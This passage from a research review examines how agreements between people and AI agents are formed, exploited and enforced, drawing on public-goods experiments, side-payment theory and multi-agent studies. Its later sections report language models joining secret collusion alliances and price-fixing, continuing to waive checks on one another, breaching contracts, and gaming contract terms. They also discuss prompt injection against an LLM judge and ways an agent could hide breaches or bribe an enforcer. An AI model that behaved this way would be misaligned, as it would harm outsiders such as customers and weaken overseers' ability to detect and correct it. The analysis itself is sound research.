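| 3 | 23.3 | 44 | 38.3 | 59 |
| 4 | 31.5 | – | 51.5 | – |

When $a$ is 0.4 and all four players are about to join, a player who stays out earns 44 instead of 31.5 if the other three go ahead. Three selfish players would go ahead, because each earns 23.3 rather than the 20 they would get with no organization. But if only three are about to join, none of them can gain by staying out. The remaining two would earn only 15 each, so they would vote the organization down and everyone would get 20. Selfish players should therefore form organizations of three. When $a$ is 0.65, two members are enough to make an organization worthwhile, so the predicted size is two.

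The players mostly did something else. Eleven groups played each version, and the table counts the organizations they formed.

| Members | $a = 0.4$ (predicted size 3) | $a = 0.65$ (predicted size 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 15 |
| 3 | 15 | 22 |
| 4 | 79 | 90 |
| Total formed | 95 of 220 attempts | 132 of 216 attempts |

When only three players were willing to join, they went ahead 23% of the time with $a$ at 0.4 and 37% with $a$ at 0.65. When all four were willing, the rates were 69% and 91%.

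Kosfeld and colleagues explain this by fairness. In a standard economic model of envy, a player in a group of four loses $\alpha/3$ for every point by which another player is ahead. With $a$ at 0.4, a member of a three-player organization is 20.7 points behind the outsider, so joining is worth

$$23.3 - \frac{20.7\,\alpha}{3}.$$

This is less than 20 if $\alpha$ is above 0.48, so even a mildly envious player would vote no. When $a$ is 0.65, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 2.7 (the paper prints 2.23). A player loses more by voting no there, which fits the higher rate of acceptance.

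But selfish players might also have voted no, because the same four people played together for 20 rounds and refusing to go ahead with three could push the fourth to join next time. Members also had less to lose by refusing than the theory assumes, because people contributed something even without an organization. They gave an average of 4.2 points when $a$ was 0.4 and 8.5 when it was 0.65, which implies earnings of about 22.5 and 33.6 points each. A three-player organization at the lower value would therefore gain each member less than 1 point. The two-player organization that the theory predicts at the higher value would leave each member almost 9 points worse off if the outsiders gave nothing.

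Insisting on full membership produced full cooperation when it worked, but when it failed, groups often had no organization at all. With $a$ at 0.4, groups that could form organizations contributed 10.6 on average over all rounds, compared with 5.0 for groups that couldn't. With $a$ at 0.65, the averages were 14.1 and 12.4, which is not a significant difference.

In the main experiment, members had no choice but to contribute, as under an action contract. In another version with 52 people, members could hold back and pay a penalty. They learned more slowly but otherwise behaved much the same.

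### Paying for punishment in advance

*An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* (Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski, 2012) compared funding punishment in advance, as people fund a police force, with punishing free-riders directly. In the main part of the experiment, eight groups of five people could do both.

Each player could sit out a round for a guaranteed €0.40 or take part and decide whether to put €0.50 into a pot that was multiplied by 3.1. Before seeing who had contributed, players could also pay €0.50 into a police fund, and each payment added €1 to the fine for every free-rider. Once they knew the contributions, they could instead fine free-riders €1 each, at a cost of €0.50 per free-rider.

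For the first ten rounds, only people who hadn't contributed to the pot could face a fine, and players rarely used either kind of punishment. The researchers then extended the fines to people who contributed to the pot but didn't pay for punishment. Over the last ten of the remaining 15 rounds, most players in a group paid into the police fund 87.5% of the time, and direct punishment almost disappeared.

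They kept paying because, if the other four players fund the police, a contributor who stops paying saves €0.50 but faces a fine of €4. Yet the group spends more on police than it needs to. Free-riding on the pot gains a player only €0.19, so a single payment, which creates a fine of €1, would be enough to deter it. If all five contribute to the pot and fund the police, each earns €0.55 a round, compared with €1.05 if they all contributed and nobody paid for police. In six other groups, where the fund was the only form of punishment, the extended fines increased cooperation but cut average earnings by about a third.

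Traulsen and colleagues deliberately chose an inefficient fund to test whether people would give up earnings for stability. They conclude that the players democratically built a punishment organization. But the players never voted on the rule that kept the fund going, which fined people for not paying into it. Paying €0.50 to avoid a €4 fine is also weak evidence that people prefer a police force.

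### Voting between formal and informal sanctions

Markussen and colleagues let people vote on sanctions. In their main experiment, 260 people in groups of five played 28 rounds, in seven blocks of four. The first block had no sanctions. Before each later block, the group chose by majority vote between two of three options: no sanctions, informal sanctions and formal sanctions. Under informal sanctions, a player could spend 1 point to take 4 from another player. Formal sanctions automatically fined players for each point they kept, and also charged every player a fixed fee each round.

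Keeping a point gained a player 0.6, so a fine of 0.8 per point was enough to deter free-riding and a fine of 0.4 was not. Selfish players would each earn 20 without sanctions and 40, minus the fee, under the larger fine. They should therefore vote for the larger fine whether the fee is 2 or 8, and never for the smaller fine.

The groups cared more about the fee. In their first vote between formal sanctions and none, more than 70% chose the larger fine when the fee was 2, but fewer than 20% did when it was 8. Nearly 60% chose the smaller fine when its fee was low, though that fine shouldn't deter anyone. The table shows how the groups voted on informal sanctions.

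| Fine per point | Fee | Chose informal over none, first time | Chose informal over none, second time | Chose formal over informal, last vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 | 21% | 50% | 57% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 25% | 50% | About a third |
| 0.4 | 2 | 14% | 64% | Under 40% |
| 0.4 | 8 | 25% | 67% | None |

Avoiding the higher fee was sensible given how people behaved. When the larger fine came with the fee of 8, people who played without sanctions contributed about 11 points and earned 31. With the fine, people contributed about 19 and earned 39 before the fee, which left them with 31. In a companion experiment, *State or Nature?* (Kamei, Putterman and Tyran, 2014) let groups design their own formal sanctions, which were popular and efficient when there was no up-front cost.

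Informal sanctions became more popular with experience, as in the experiment of Gürerk and colleagues, but people don't always come to favor them. In *Endogenous Choice of Institutional Punishment Mechanisms to Promote Social Cooperation* (Botelho, Harrison and colleagues, 2019), people played with and without punishment before a vote, and a clear majority still voted against punishment. They voted once, whereas the groups in the other two studies could reconsider. The price of punishing may also matter, since people earn less if they spend more on sanctions than they gain from cooperation.

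Another drawback of informal sanctions is that people sometimes punish those who cooperate. A player who has lost points for free-riding may take revenge on the high contributors, who are the most likely to have punished them. Markussen and colleagues found some of this, although most punishment went to low contributors. People who had been punished for contributing more than the group's median were later more likely to vote for formal sanctions over informal ones. The experiment probably understates the problem because players couldn't tell who had punished them, which made targeted revenge difficult. An elected judge may help. Fehr and Williams report in *Creating an Efficient Culture of Cooperation* that punishment of cooperators disappeared when judges made the decisions.

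### Chosen and imposed rules

To test whether a rule works better because people chose it, Markussen and colleagues compared groups that were assigned sanctions with groups that had voted for the same sanctions after the same sequence of play.

| Sanctions | Contribution when chosen | Contribution when assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Informal | 18.8 (4 groups) | 14.8 (6 groups) |
| Formal, with the smaller fine and fee | 13.7 (7 groups) | 11.5 (9 groups) |

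Groups that had chosen informal sanctions also earned more, 35.6 points a round compared with 22.7. But the samples are very small, and the difference for formal sanctions is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. More cooperative groups may also vote differently. The researchers found no sign of this among individual voters, though it would be hard to detect with four groups.

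Two of the same researchers, Markussen and Tyran (2023), later reviewed the wider literature in *Is There a Dividend of Democracy?* They list many experiments in which chosen rules produced more cooperation than imposed ones, and a considerable number in which choosing made no difference. They suggest three reasons why choosing might help. Cooperative people may be more likely to vote for sanctions, a vote may signal that the voter intends to cooperate, and people may feel more obliged to follow a rule they had a say in. Only the last two are effects of voting itself. Some experimenters isolate them by holding a vote, overriding it at random, and comparing people who voted the same way.

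Voting can also backfire. In one experiment covered by the review, it made those who had voted for sanctions more cooperative and those who had lost the vote less cooperative, by about the same amount. A study in Switzerland found that voting helped, but when other researchers repeated it in China, people cooperated more under imposed rules. *The Influence of Indirect Democracy and Leadership Choice on Cooperation* (Schories, 2022) found a large benefit when a group's leader chose the rule, but only if the group had elected that leader.

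Comparing successful votes with imposed rules also leaves out the groups that never adopt a rule. With $a$ at 0.65, Kosfeld and colleagues' groups contributed 8.5 points in rounds when no organization formed, compared with 12.4 in groups that never had the option to form one. *The choice of institutions to solve cooperation problems* (Dannenberg and Gallier, 2020), a survey, finds that cooperation tends to be higher under chosen institutions. But it does not conclude that letting people choose is better than imposing enforcement from outside, because many players fail to adopt an institution and then often do poorly.

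The groups most in need of enforcement may be the worst at setting it up. Eriksson and Strimling (2012), in *The Hard Problem of Cooperation*, grouped people by how much they had cooperated in an earlier game. Even the uncooperative groups contributed a great deal under imposed rules with high punishments, but they failed to reach high levels of cooperation when they had to develop the rules by voting.

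## How agents exploit agreements, and who is harmed

An agent can exploit an agreement when someone proposes the terms, when agents decide whether to join, when they carry out the terms, or when they settle up. The table sorts the exploits by stage and shows what each one depends on.

| Stage | Exploit | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing | The proposer keeps nearly all the gain | Theory |
| Proposing | A player strengthens its position with an earlier deal or promise | Theory |
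| Joining | An agent stays out of a mediator's coalition and benefits from its cooperation | Agents learned it in training |
| Joining | An agent accepts a deal and then defects | Evolutionary models |
| Performing | A Diplomacy agent betrays a partner once retaliation is weak | Researchers tuned an agent to do it, for a tiny gain |
| Performing | An agent meets the terms but defeats their purpose | Mostly theory |
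| Settling | A customer withholds the last payment | Language models did it without special training |

Staying out of a coalition is a single decision that a learning agent can try thousands of times. The exploits that theory predicts when agents propose agreements are harder to find, because an agent has to write its own terms and foresee how the others will respond. Agents trained with MOCA had little opportunity to discover these exploits because they chose only the size of a transfer, whereas language models can write any terms.

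### Signing one deal to improve the next

Christoffersen and colleagues' welfare theorem assumes that only one agent proposes contracts. An appendix to *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* gives an example in which two agents can propose, and the result may be inefficient because one agent signs a deal that improves its position before the next deal.

For example, suppose agents A and B can earn 10 by working together and nothing apart. B will propose how to divide the 10, and can keep almost all of it because A would otherwise get nothing. But A can first make a deal with a third agent, C, to dig A a private well that would let A earn 5 alone. A pays C 3 to cover the cost of digging. B then has to offer A at least 5.

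| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A has no well | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| A buys a well | 2 | 5 | 0 | 7 |

A and B still work together, so nobody uses the well and the digging wastes 3. If A alone could make proposals, it would go straight to B and ask for the whole 10. If B alone could make them, A could not buy the well. B would be willing to pay A a little over 2 not to dig, but the well already exists by the time B can make a proposal.

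### Promises that need no consent

*Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2000) studies players who can bind themselves without anyone's consent, unlike the signers of a transfer contract. All players simultaneously promise payments that depend on the actions taken, then play the game with those payments in force.

In one of their examples, two people can each contribute one unit to a public good at a cost of 5. The first unit is worth 4 to each person and the second is worth 3. If both contribute, each gains 2, but if only one does, that person loses 1 and the other gains 4. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. An obvious remedy is for each to promise to pay the other 2 for contributing. Contributing then never leaves a person worse off than refusing, so both contributing is an equilibrium.

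But the first player can do better by instead promising the second player 1.1 for every contribution that either of them makes.

| Promises | Who contributes | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Each pays 2 if the other contributes | Both | 2 | 2 |
| First player switches to 1.1 per contribution | Second player only | 2.9 | 0.1 |

The second player loses only 1 by contributing alone, so 1.1 is enough to persuade it. The promise also makes the first player pay 1.1 if it contributes itself. This cancels more than half of the reward the second player had offered it, so the first player prefers not to contribute. The second player is equally tempted to rewrite its own promise, and Jackson and Wilkie prove that every equilibrium of this game with promises is inefficient.

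The trick is profitable only if the player's greed motive is larger than the other player's fear motive. To be the only defector, a player has to pay the other enough to make up for cooperating alone, and that payment equals the other's fear motive. In return, the player gains its own greed motive over mutual cooperation. In the public goods example, greed is worth 2 and fear is worth 1, so the trick is profitable. In the running example, both are worth 1, so a lone defector ends with 3 − 1 = 2 after the payment, the same as under mutual cooperation.

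Jackson and Wilkie's theorems therefore imply that mutual cooperation can still be an equilibrium outcome in the running example, and that it is the only one if players don't randomize over their promises. But cooperation would fail if the payoff for defecting against a cooperator were even slightly above 3, such as 3.1.

A third player makes efficient outcomes easier to support, even if that player has no moves in the game and only holds money in escrow. With two players, either can cancel the other's promise by promising to hand the money back. With three, a player can promise a large sum to each of the other two if it departs from the plan. Acting alone, one of them would have to return twice what it received to cancel this promise. The protection weakens if the other two act together, because they can return the money jointly. Taking turns also helps two players somewhat. *Alternate contracts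 for side payments* finds that alternating offers preserve more efficient outcomes, of a certain type, than simultaneous ones.

### Promising in small steps

A player can use a promise to make a threat credible. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) illustrates this with a version of Chicken.

| | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 goes straight |
|---|---|---|
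| **Player 1 swerves** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **Player 1 goes straight** | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

Welfare is highest when player 1 swerves and player 2 goes straight. Suppose player 1 promises to pay 20 if that happens. Player 1 would then get −19 from that outcome, which is worse than a crash, so it will go straight whatever player 2 does. Player 2's best response is to swerve. Player 1 gets 2 instead of 1 and never pays the 20, while welfare falls from 3 to 2.

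One remedy is a second vote, in which any player can void all the promises and return everyone to the original game. This gives players much the same protection as the unanimous consent required in Christoffersen and colleagues' contracts. Geffner and colleagues think the second vote is usually unrealistic, because it assumes that players can cancel each other's binding commitments.

Their preferred remedy is to limit how much a player can promise at a time. The players make small, public promises over several rounds, and each new round requires everyone's consent. If anyone objects, the promises so far remain in force and the players choose their actions.

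In one example, two players each get 0 if both choose A and lose 2 if their choices differ. If both choose B, the first player gets 10 and the second loses 3. In each of six rounds, the first player can promise the second another 1 if both choose B, which brings the payoffs for joint B to 4 and 3. If either player departs from this plan, both end the process and choose A. The limit of 1 per round keeps this threat credible because a single promise is too small to outweigh the loss of 2 when choices differ. In the Chicken game, a low limit would rule out the promise of 20, and player 2 could end the process before smaller promises added up to a threat.

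Geffner and colleagues prove that this works from any Nash equilibrium that small changes in the payoffs don't destroy. If the limit is low enough, any division of the highest possible welfare that leaves every player better off than in that equilibrium can be reached in some subgame-perfect equilibrium. The number of rounds their method needs is inversely proportional to the limit.

The theorem doesn't show that players will find this equilibrium. They may disagree over which division to aim for, and the promises can introduce new, inefficient equilibria. The paper argues that these can't be much worse than the original one because anyone can stop after the first round. This would be worth testing on learning agents, which have trouble with long sequences of commitments even when nobody tries to exploit them.

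### Following the letter of the contract

An agent can also do what a contract rewards without producing what the other signers wanted. In Cleanup, the contract rewards an agent for each piece of waste it removes, but apple growth depends on how much waste remains.

Suppose the river has 20 dirty squares and one more becomes dirty every second step. The wage is 0.5 per piece of waste removed. The orchard produces one apple per step when the river is clean and half that rate when 20 squares are dirty. The table compares two cleaners over 1,000 steps, one that first clears the river and one that only removes new waste. It ignores the short time the initial clearing takes.

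| | Pieces removed | Cleaner's wages | Apples | Left for the others after wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clears the river, then keeps it clean | 520 | 260 | 1,000 | 740 |
| Removes only new waste | 500 | 250 | 500 | 250 |

Clearing the river earns the cleaner only 10 more, although it is worth 490 to the others. The cleaner does better to leave the 20 squares dirty if that saves it enough walking to pick more than 10 apples for itself. It still complies with the contract, because it has removed waste for its wages.

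Cleanup's rules don't let agents put waste into the water. If they did, an agent could repeatedly dump a piece, remove it and collect the wage. Paying for each step that the river stays clean would remove both problems when there is one cleaner, but with two it would pay an idle cleaner as much as a working one.

Christoffersen and colleagues report no gaming of their Cleanup contract. Their main measure was welfare, which would reveal a serious loss but might miss a cleaner that was slightly less thorough than it could be. In Song and Han's evolutionary model, some signers left and still collected a reward, which is similar to gaming a contract. For learning agents with transfer contracts, however, gaming is still mainly a predicted danger. It should matter more when the people writing the terms don't fully know the rules of the game.

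### Deals against outsiders

An agreement can also harm outsiders when every signer keeps it. The alliances in Gifting and the binding deals in Diplomacy both harmed the players left out. Contracts that need every player's consent avoid this within the game, but non-players affected by the game, such as a company's customers, have no veto.

Price-fixing is the standard case. Suppose two firms with equal costs sell the same product, and together could earn 100 by charging the monopoly price. Normally each undercuts the other until neither makes a profit. Jackson and Wilkie show that side payments can prevent this. Each firm promises to pay the other 50 if it undercuts the monopoly price. A firm that undercuts could take almost all of the 100, but after paying 50 it is no better off than if it had kept to the price. Each firm earns 50, neither pays the other, and customers pay the monopoly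 price.

The result changes if the firms choose how much to produce instead of setting prices. In Jackson and Wilkie's example, scaled so that a monopoly would earn 25, each of the two firms could secure at least 20 by paying the other to stay out of the market. No division of 25 gives both firms 20, so they cannot sustain the monopoly outcome. Customers here are protected by the same manipulation that prevents two people from funding a public good. With three or more firms, collusion becomes possible again, so a contracting system that makes cooperation easier can also make cartels easier to form.

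*Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment* (2025) distinguishes explicit collusion, in which agents exchange strategic information directly, from implicit collusion, in which they arrive at a common strategy without communicating. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, tested whether language models would choose to collude explicitly. They offered one of four agents either a private message channel or secret strategic hints. That agent could invite a partner to share the tool, and the alliance formed only if the partner agreed. The standard offer stated that the tool was secret and unfair to the other agents.

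Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B refused every standard offer. But when the offer didn't mention the unfairness, Claude accepted the private channel every time and the hints about half the time, while Qwen accepted the private channel 58% of the time and the hints 90% of the time.

Some alliances never formed because they required a partner's consent. GPT-4.1 accepted the hints every time they were offered, but it invited Claude 97% of the time, and Claude always refused. Only 3% of the offers to GPT-4.1 led to an active alliance.

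Zeng and Rudzicz then had four small open models play two games with the tools. In Liar's Bar, a bluffing card game, players can challenge a claim they think is false. Allies used the private channel to show each other their cards and agree not to challenge each other. Their challenge rate fell from 97.6% to 30.7%, and their average score rose from about 10 points a game to 32. In a text version of Cleanup, the outsiders almost stopped cleaning and firing their beams, and their cumulative scores levelled off while the allies kept earning. An equality index, where 1 means equal rewards, fell from 0.94 without the tools to 0.79 with hints and 0.67 with private messages.

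The results with private messages are more informative, because the agents had to work out their own pacts. In Liar's Bar, allies received hints not to challenge each other, so the results with hints reflect obedience as much as collusion. The game results also come from models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and only three random seeds, so they don't show how well stronger models would collude.

Agreements of this sort may also persist after the reward for them ends. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) found that pairs of language models usually kept waiving checks on each other's work after the incentive stopped, including pairs that had begun with an explicit agreement.

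Nobody enforced the pacts in either experiment, and the allies transferred no reward. Collusion's usual weakness is that members cheat each other, so enforcement could make it more stable. For example, a binding contract with a large enough penalty for undercutting would have removed Claude's reason to break its price-fixing agreements in the vending machine simulation.

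## The assumption that someone else enforces

A penalty for undercutting can hold a cartel together only if somebody notices the undercutting and collects the penalty. In most of the experiments where agreements held, the researchers' software did both, instantly and at no cost to the agents.

### Five tasks

Suppose several agents have hired two cleaners for a river. Someone has to observe whether the river is getting cleaner, work out which cleaner is responsible for any failure, and interpret the terms, such as whether pushing waste downstream counts as cleaning. The enforcer then has to impose the consequence, such as a fine or a lost wage. Throughout, it has to resist interference from parties who might hide evidence, bribe it or shut it down.

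The table shows who did each job. "Game code" in the last column means the agents had no action that could affect the enforcer.

| Case | Observes | Attributes | Interprets | Imposes | Resists interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action contracts in Gifting | Game code | Game code | Game code | Game code | Game code |
| Transfer contracts | Game code | Game code | Game code | Game code | Game code |
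| Mediators | Game code | Game code | Mediator | Mediator | Game code |
| Reward exchange | Game code | Not needed | Not needed | Game code | Game code |
| Diplomacy, non-binding contracts | Game code | Game code | Other agents | Other agents | Nobody |
| CoopEval and coded contracts in CT-Bench | Game code | Game code | Game code | Game code | Game code |
| Natural language contracts in CT-Bench | Game code | Game code | Language model judge | Game code | Not tested |
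| ContractSim | The other party, in part | Nobody | The other party | The other party, by stopping | Nobody |
| Evolutionary models | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed, or a paid institution | Assumed |
| Human groups, informal sanctions | Laboratory software | Laboratory software | Other members | Other members | Anonymity, in part |
| Human groups, formal sanctions | Laboratory software | Laboratory software | Laboratory software | Paid institution | Laboratory software |

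Even when agents punished breaches themselves, they relied on software to show them what the other agents had done. The Diplomacy agents of Kramár and colleagues could retaliate reliably because the game reveals every order. Tewolde and colleagues point out that repetition needs no enforceable commitment, but their models received an accurate record of the last three rounds. These experiments show how agents respond to good evidence of a breach, but not whether they could gather that evidence themselves.

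ContractSim comes closest to an ordinary business dispute. The customer sees what arrives, but only the caterer sees ingredient prices, spoilage and how much of its own order arrived. When a delivery is short, the customer can't tell bad luck from cheating. A clause excusing lost shipments would depend on facts that only the caterer knows.

Reward exchange needs the least enforcement because nobody has to judge individual actions. It still requires someone to measure each agent's reward, which is trivial in a grid world but harder when a company's agent could understate its profits.

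In CT-Bench, Qwen3-235B judged the natural language contracts and was also one of the six models playing, so in some games the judge and both players were copies of the same model. Wyse and colleagues found almost no errors among the moves the judge approved, but that count excludes moves it wrongly refused. The judge also read the players' entire negotiation, so a dishonest player could include instructions to the judge in its messages. Fake administrator commands sometimes worked on the Diplomacy models, but Wyse and colleagues did not report a similar test on their judge.

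### Imperfect detection and agents that cannot pay

In the running example, an enforcer that detects a breach with probability $q$ and takes $f$ from the defector deters defection only if $qf > 1$. The payment of 1.5 that Christoffersen and colleagues use to illustrate their contracts is enough only if $q$ is above 2/3. If $q$ is 0.6, a player that defects against a cooperator expects $3 - 0.9 = 2.1$, slightly more than the 2 it would get by cooperating.

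Wrongful fines weaken the incentive too. If the enforcer fines a cooperator by mistake with probability $e$, only the difference between the two probabilities deters breach:

$$(q - e)f > 1.$$

With $q$ at 80% and $f$ at 1.5, the contract works when $e$ is 10% but fails when it is 15%.

A larger fine can make up for poor detection, but only if the agent can pay it. Let $K$ be the most an agent can pay. The table shows whether any fine up to $K$ deters defection when no fines are wrongful.

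| Chance of detection | Fine must exceed | $K = 1$ | $K = 1.5$ | $K = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 80% | 1.25 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 60% | 1.67 | No | No | Yes |
| 30% | 3.33 | No | No | No |

More elaborate terms don't help in a single round. Suppose a contract has player 2 pay player 1 an amount $x$ whenever neither is caught defecting. If player 1 is caught, the contract can at most withhold $x$ and make it pay $K$, so its expected loss from defecting is at most $q(K + x)$. For player 2, who no longer pays $x$ if caught, the most it can be is $q(K - x)$. For mutual cooperation to be strictly better for both players than defecting alone, both losses have to exceed 1, so their sum, $2qK$, has to exceed 2. No contract between the two players can achieve this when $qK$ is 1 or less.

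An outsider can get around this limit by paying the players. With $K = 1$ and 80% detection, a bonus of slightly more than 0.25 for each player who isn't caught would be enough, because a defector would then risk losing the bonus as well as paying the fine.

It also matters who receives the fine. Suppose players can pay only out of what they earn in the round. A player that defects against another defector earns 1, so if an institution collects the fines, the player keeps at least $1 - q$ on average, whereas cooperating would earn it 0. Mutual defection therefore remains an equilibrium unless detection is certain. A transfer contract does better because the fine goes to the lone cooperator, and the defector has earned 3 to pay it from. Cooperation is then dominant whenever $q$ is above 1/3 and the contract sets a high enough payment.

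Most of the experiments put little or no limit on debt. In Harvest, Christoffersen and colleagues let a contract charge up to 10 for an apple worth 1, and the code simply subtracted the charge. Their welfare theorem assumes even larger transfers, up to $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in one step. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, that is 100 times $R_{\max}$. CT-Bench is more realistic on this point, since Wyse and colleagues capped points payments at 20 so that no player could end below zero.

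### Gaps in the terms

Code can enforce only what the terms cover, and real contracts leave much out. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare an incomplete contract to a badly specified reward function for an AI system. They give several reasons why contracts have gaps. The parties can't foresee everything, drafting takes effort, and a court can't verify some facts at reasonable cost. Sometimes one party keeps quiet about a gap because raising it would reveal private information. The parties may also leave a gap on purpose, expecting to renegotiate or to let a judge fill it when more is known.

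Even a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 is incomplete. It doesn't specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or if the peas arrive rotten. Such contracts work between people because courts and social norms supply the missing terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a worker paid for each box carried across a room. If a vase appears in the way, the worker walks around it, knowing that breaking it would lead to a pay deduction, a bad reputation or at least some embarrassment. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock it over.

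An enforcer of agents' contracts may therefore have to add missing terms as well as interpret existing ones. CT-Bench provides little evidence on whether a language model can do this. Its judge only had to decide whether a move fell under an agreement about particular tiles, not what the players would have wanted if something the agreement didn't mention, such as a vase, had appeared.

Enforcing the written terms more strictly can make matters worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite economic work on jobs where only some tasks are measurable. A teacher paid by test results may neglect creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can be better. By the same reasoning, a high wage for each piece of waste removed from a river could draw a cleaner away from useful work that the contract doesn't mention.

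Another response is to give each party a stake in the result. The points contracts in CT-Bench give a player points when its partner finishes. On some boards, one player controls the tiles next to the goal and can strand the other after securing its own route. Players in this position broke their promises 30% of the time without a contract and 21% with a points contract. The improvement is modest, but a points contract doesn't require anyone to list the tiles in advance.

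### What enforcement between AI agents could rest on

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei et al., 2025) catalogues shared systems that could govern how agents deal with each other. It proposes research directions but tests none of them. The table extrapolates by matching the paper's ideas to the five tasks, and it adds language model judges.

| Task | Tools people already use | Possible additions for agents | Remaining difficulty |
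|---|---|---|---|
| Observing | Transaction records, blockchains | Separate channels for agents' traffic, incident reports from agents | Events outside the computer system |
| Attributing | Account logins, banks' identity checks | Agent IDs tied to a person or company | Pseudonyms, labels that someone can strip out |
| Interpreting | Courts, contracts written as code | Language model judges | Gaps and ambiguous terms |
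| Imposing | Escrow, courts, smart contracts | Links from agents to these tools, ways to undo an action | Assets beyond the enforcer's reach |
| Resisting interference | Independent courts and auditors | Certified agents, outside oversight | Owners who switch an agent off, floods of false reports |

Escrow, in which a third party holds money until both sides have performed, removes the need to collect a penalty after a defection. In the running example, each player could deposit 1.5 and forfeit it if caught defecting. The deposit doesn't make defection easier to detect, so the probability of detection still has to be above 2/3. It also excludes any agent that can't raise 1.5 in advance.

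Like people, agents could use smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that move money when certain conditions hold. Chan and colleagues think this kind of software is more promising in the short term than legal threats, because it isn't clear how reliably language models respond to such threats. But a smart contract automates only the payment, so one that depends on the state of a building still needs a trustworthy outside source of information about the building.

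Legal liability would need a person or company to hold responsible, because AI agents are not legal entities. Chan and colleagues propose "identity binding", which verifies the identity of that person or company and links it to the agent, without necessarily making it public. Car number plates do the same for drivers. In the running example, this raises $K$. An agent with 1 in its account can't be deterred when detection is imperfect, but an owner who can pay 10 can be, as long as the court catches more than one breach in ten. Without the link, an owner could let an agent cheat, delete it and start another.

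Some of these tools conflict with each other. Chan and colleagues suggest rollbacks, which void or reverse an agent's actions, to remedy mistakes such as committing money to a project the user doesn't support. But if a user could reverse any commitment at will, no partner would have reason to rely on one. Somebody independent would have to decide which reversals to allow, which again requires observing and interpreting what happened.

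### More capable agents

More capable agents could plausibly write better contracts. Under high uncertainty, the models in ContractSim did worse than a simple bargaining program, so they have room to improve. More capable agents could also check a contract before signing it by working out how a selfish partner would exploit each clause.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) note in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that an agent could in principle check its partner by reading the partner's code, or by running it on test cases to predict what it will do. Theory suggests that this could reduce the losses caused by mistrust, but they report no practical applications of reading another agent's code. The partner's owner would also have to prove that the code shown was the code actually running.

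Whether agents could build enforcement themselves is more doubtful. Hughes and colleagues ended their paper on alliances by asking how a system of contracts could emerge and last without imposed enforcement. The Diplomacy experiments answer this only partly, because the researchers programmed the agents to punish. Human groups do create sanctions, though many fail to agree on any. Hammond and colleagues suggest giving agents unique identifiers so they can build reputations. In CoopEval, however, reputation was the least effective kind of mechanism, even though every record was accurate.

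The same abilities could help an agent cheat. Suppose a breach gains the agent 1, the fine is 4, and the enforcer detects half of all breaches, so the expected fine is 2. If the agent can spend 0.5 to cut the chance of detection to 10%, the expected fine falls to 0.4 and cheating earns it a net 0.1. If it can hide a breach completely for less than 1, no fine will deter it. Similarly, if the enforcer will drop a case for a bribe of $v$, a defector need never lose more than $v$, however large the official fine.

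The evidence for these dangers is uneven. ContractSim shows current models deliberately breaking contracts and explaining why in their written reasoning, but they had no reason to hide it because nobody could fine them. In the experiments with enforcement, the enforcer was usually code that the agents had no means of deceiving, so concealment and corruption are extrapolations. The main question is whether enforcers will improve as fast as the agents they watch, and none of these experiments varied the abilities of both together.

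Owners may not want honest agents, since the prompts that reduced breaches in ContractSim also reduced earnings. Sajja and colleagues conclude that real institutional incentives will be necessary, because otherwise both the agents and their owners may favour breaching contracts.

Strong enforcement has its own dangers, because the power to bind oneself supports threats as well as promises. Hammond and colleagues use the example of ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays. Suppose the data is worth 10 to its owner and the attacker demands 6. If the owner thinks there is only a 50% chance of getting the data back, paying is worth $5 - 6 = -1$, so the owner refuses. If a contract guarantees the data's return, paying is worth $10 - 6 = 4$. Both sides would then sign, because the attacker has already locked the data and the owner would lose it without a deal. An automatic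 escrow service that enforced this contract would make the next attack more profitable. Courts can refuse to uphold agreements made under duress, but a program that checks only for consent would enforce this one.

Threats are also more credible when nobody can call them off, which gives people a reason to hand decisions to machines. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated. Hammond and colleagues argue for keeping people involved in high-stakes decisions and for commitments that the parties can renegotiate when circumstances change. However, people can still fail to intervene. In 2003, during the Iraq War, an automated American missile defence system targeted a British plane. The operators had one minute to override it, but they trusted the system, and the missile killed both people on board.
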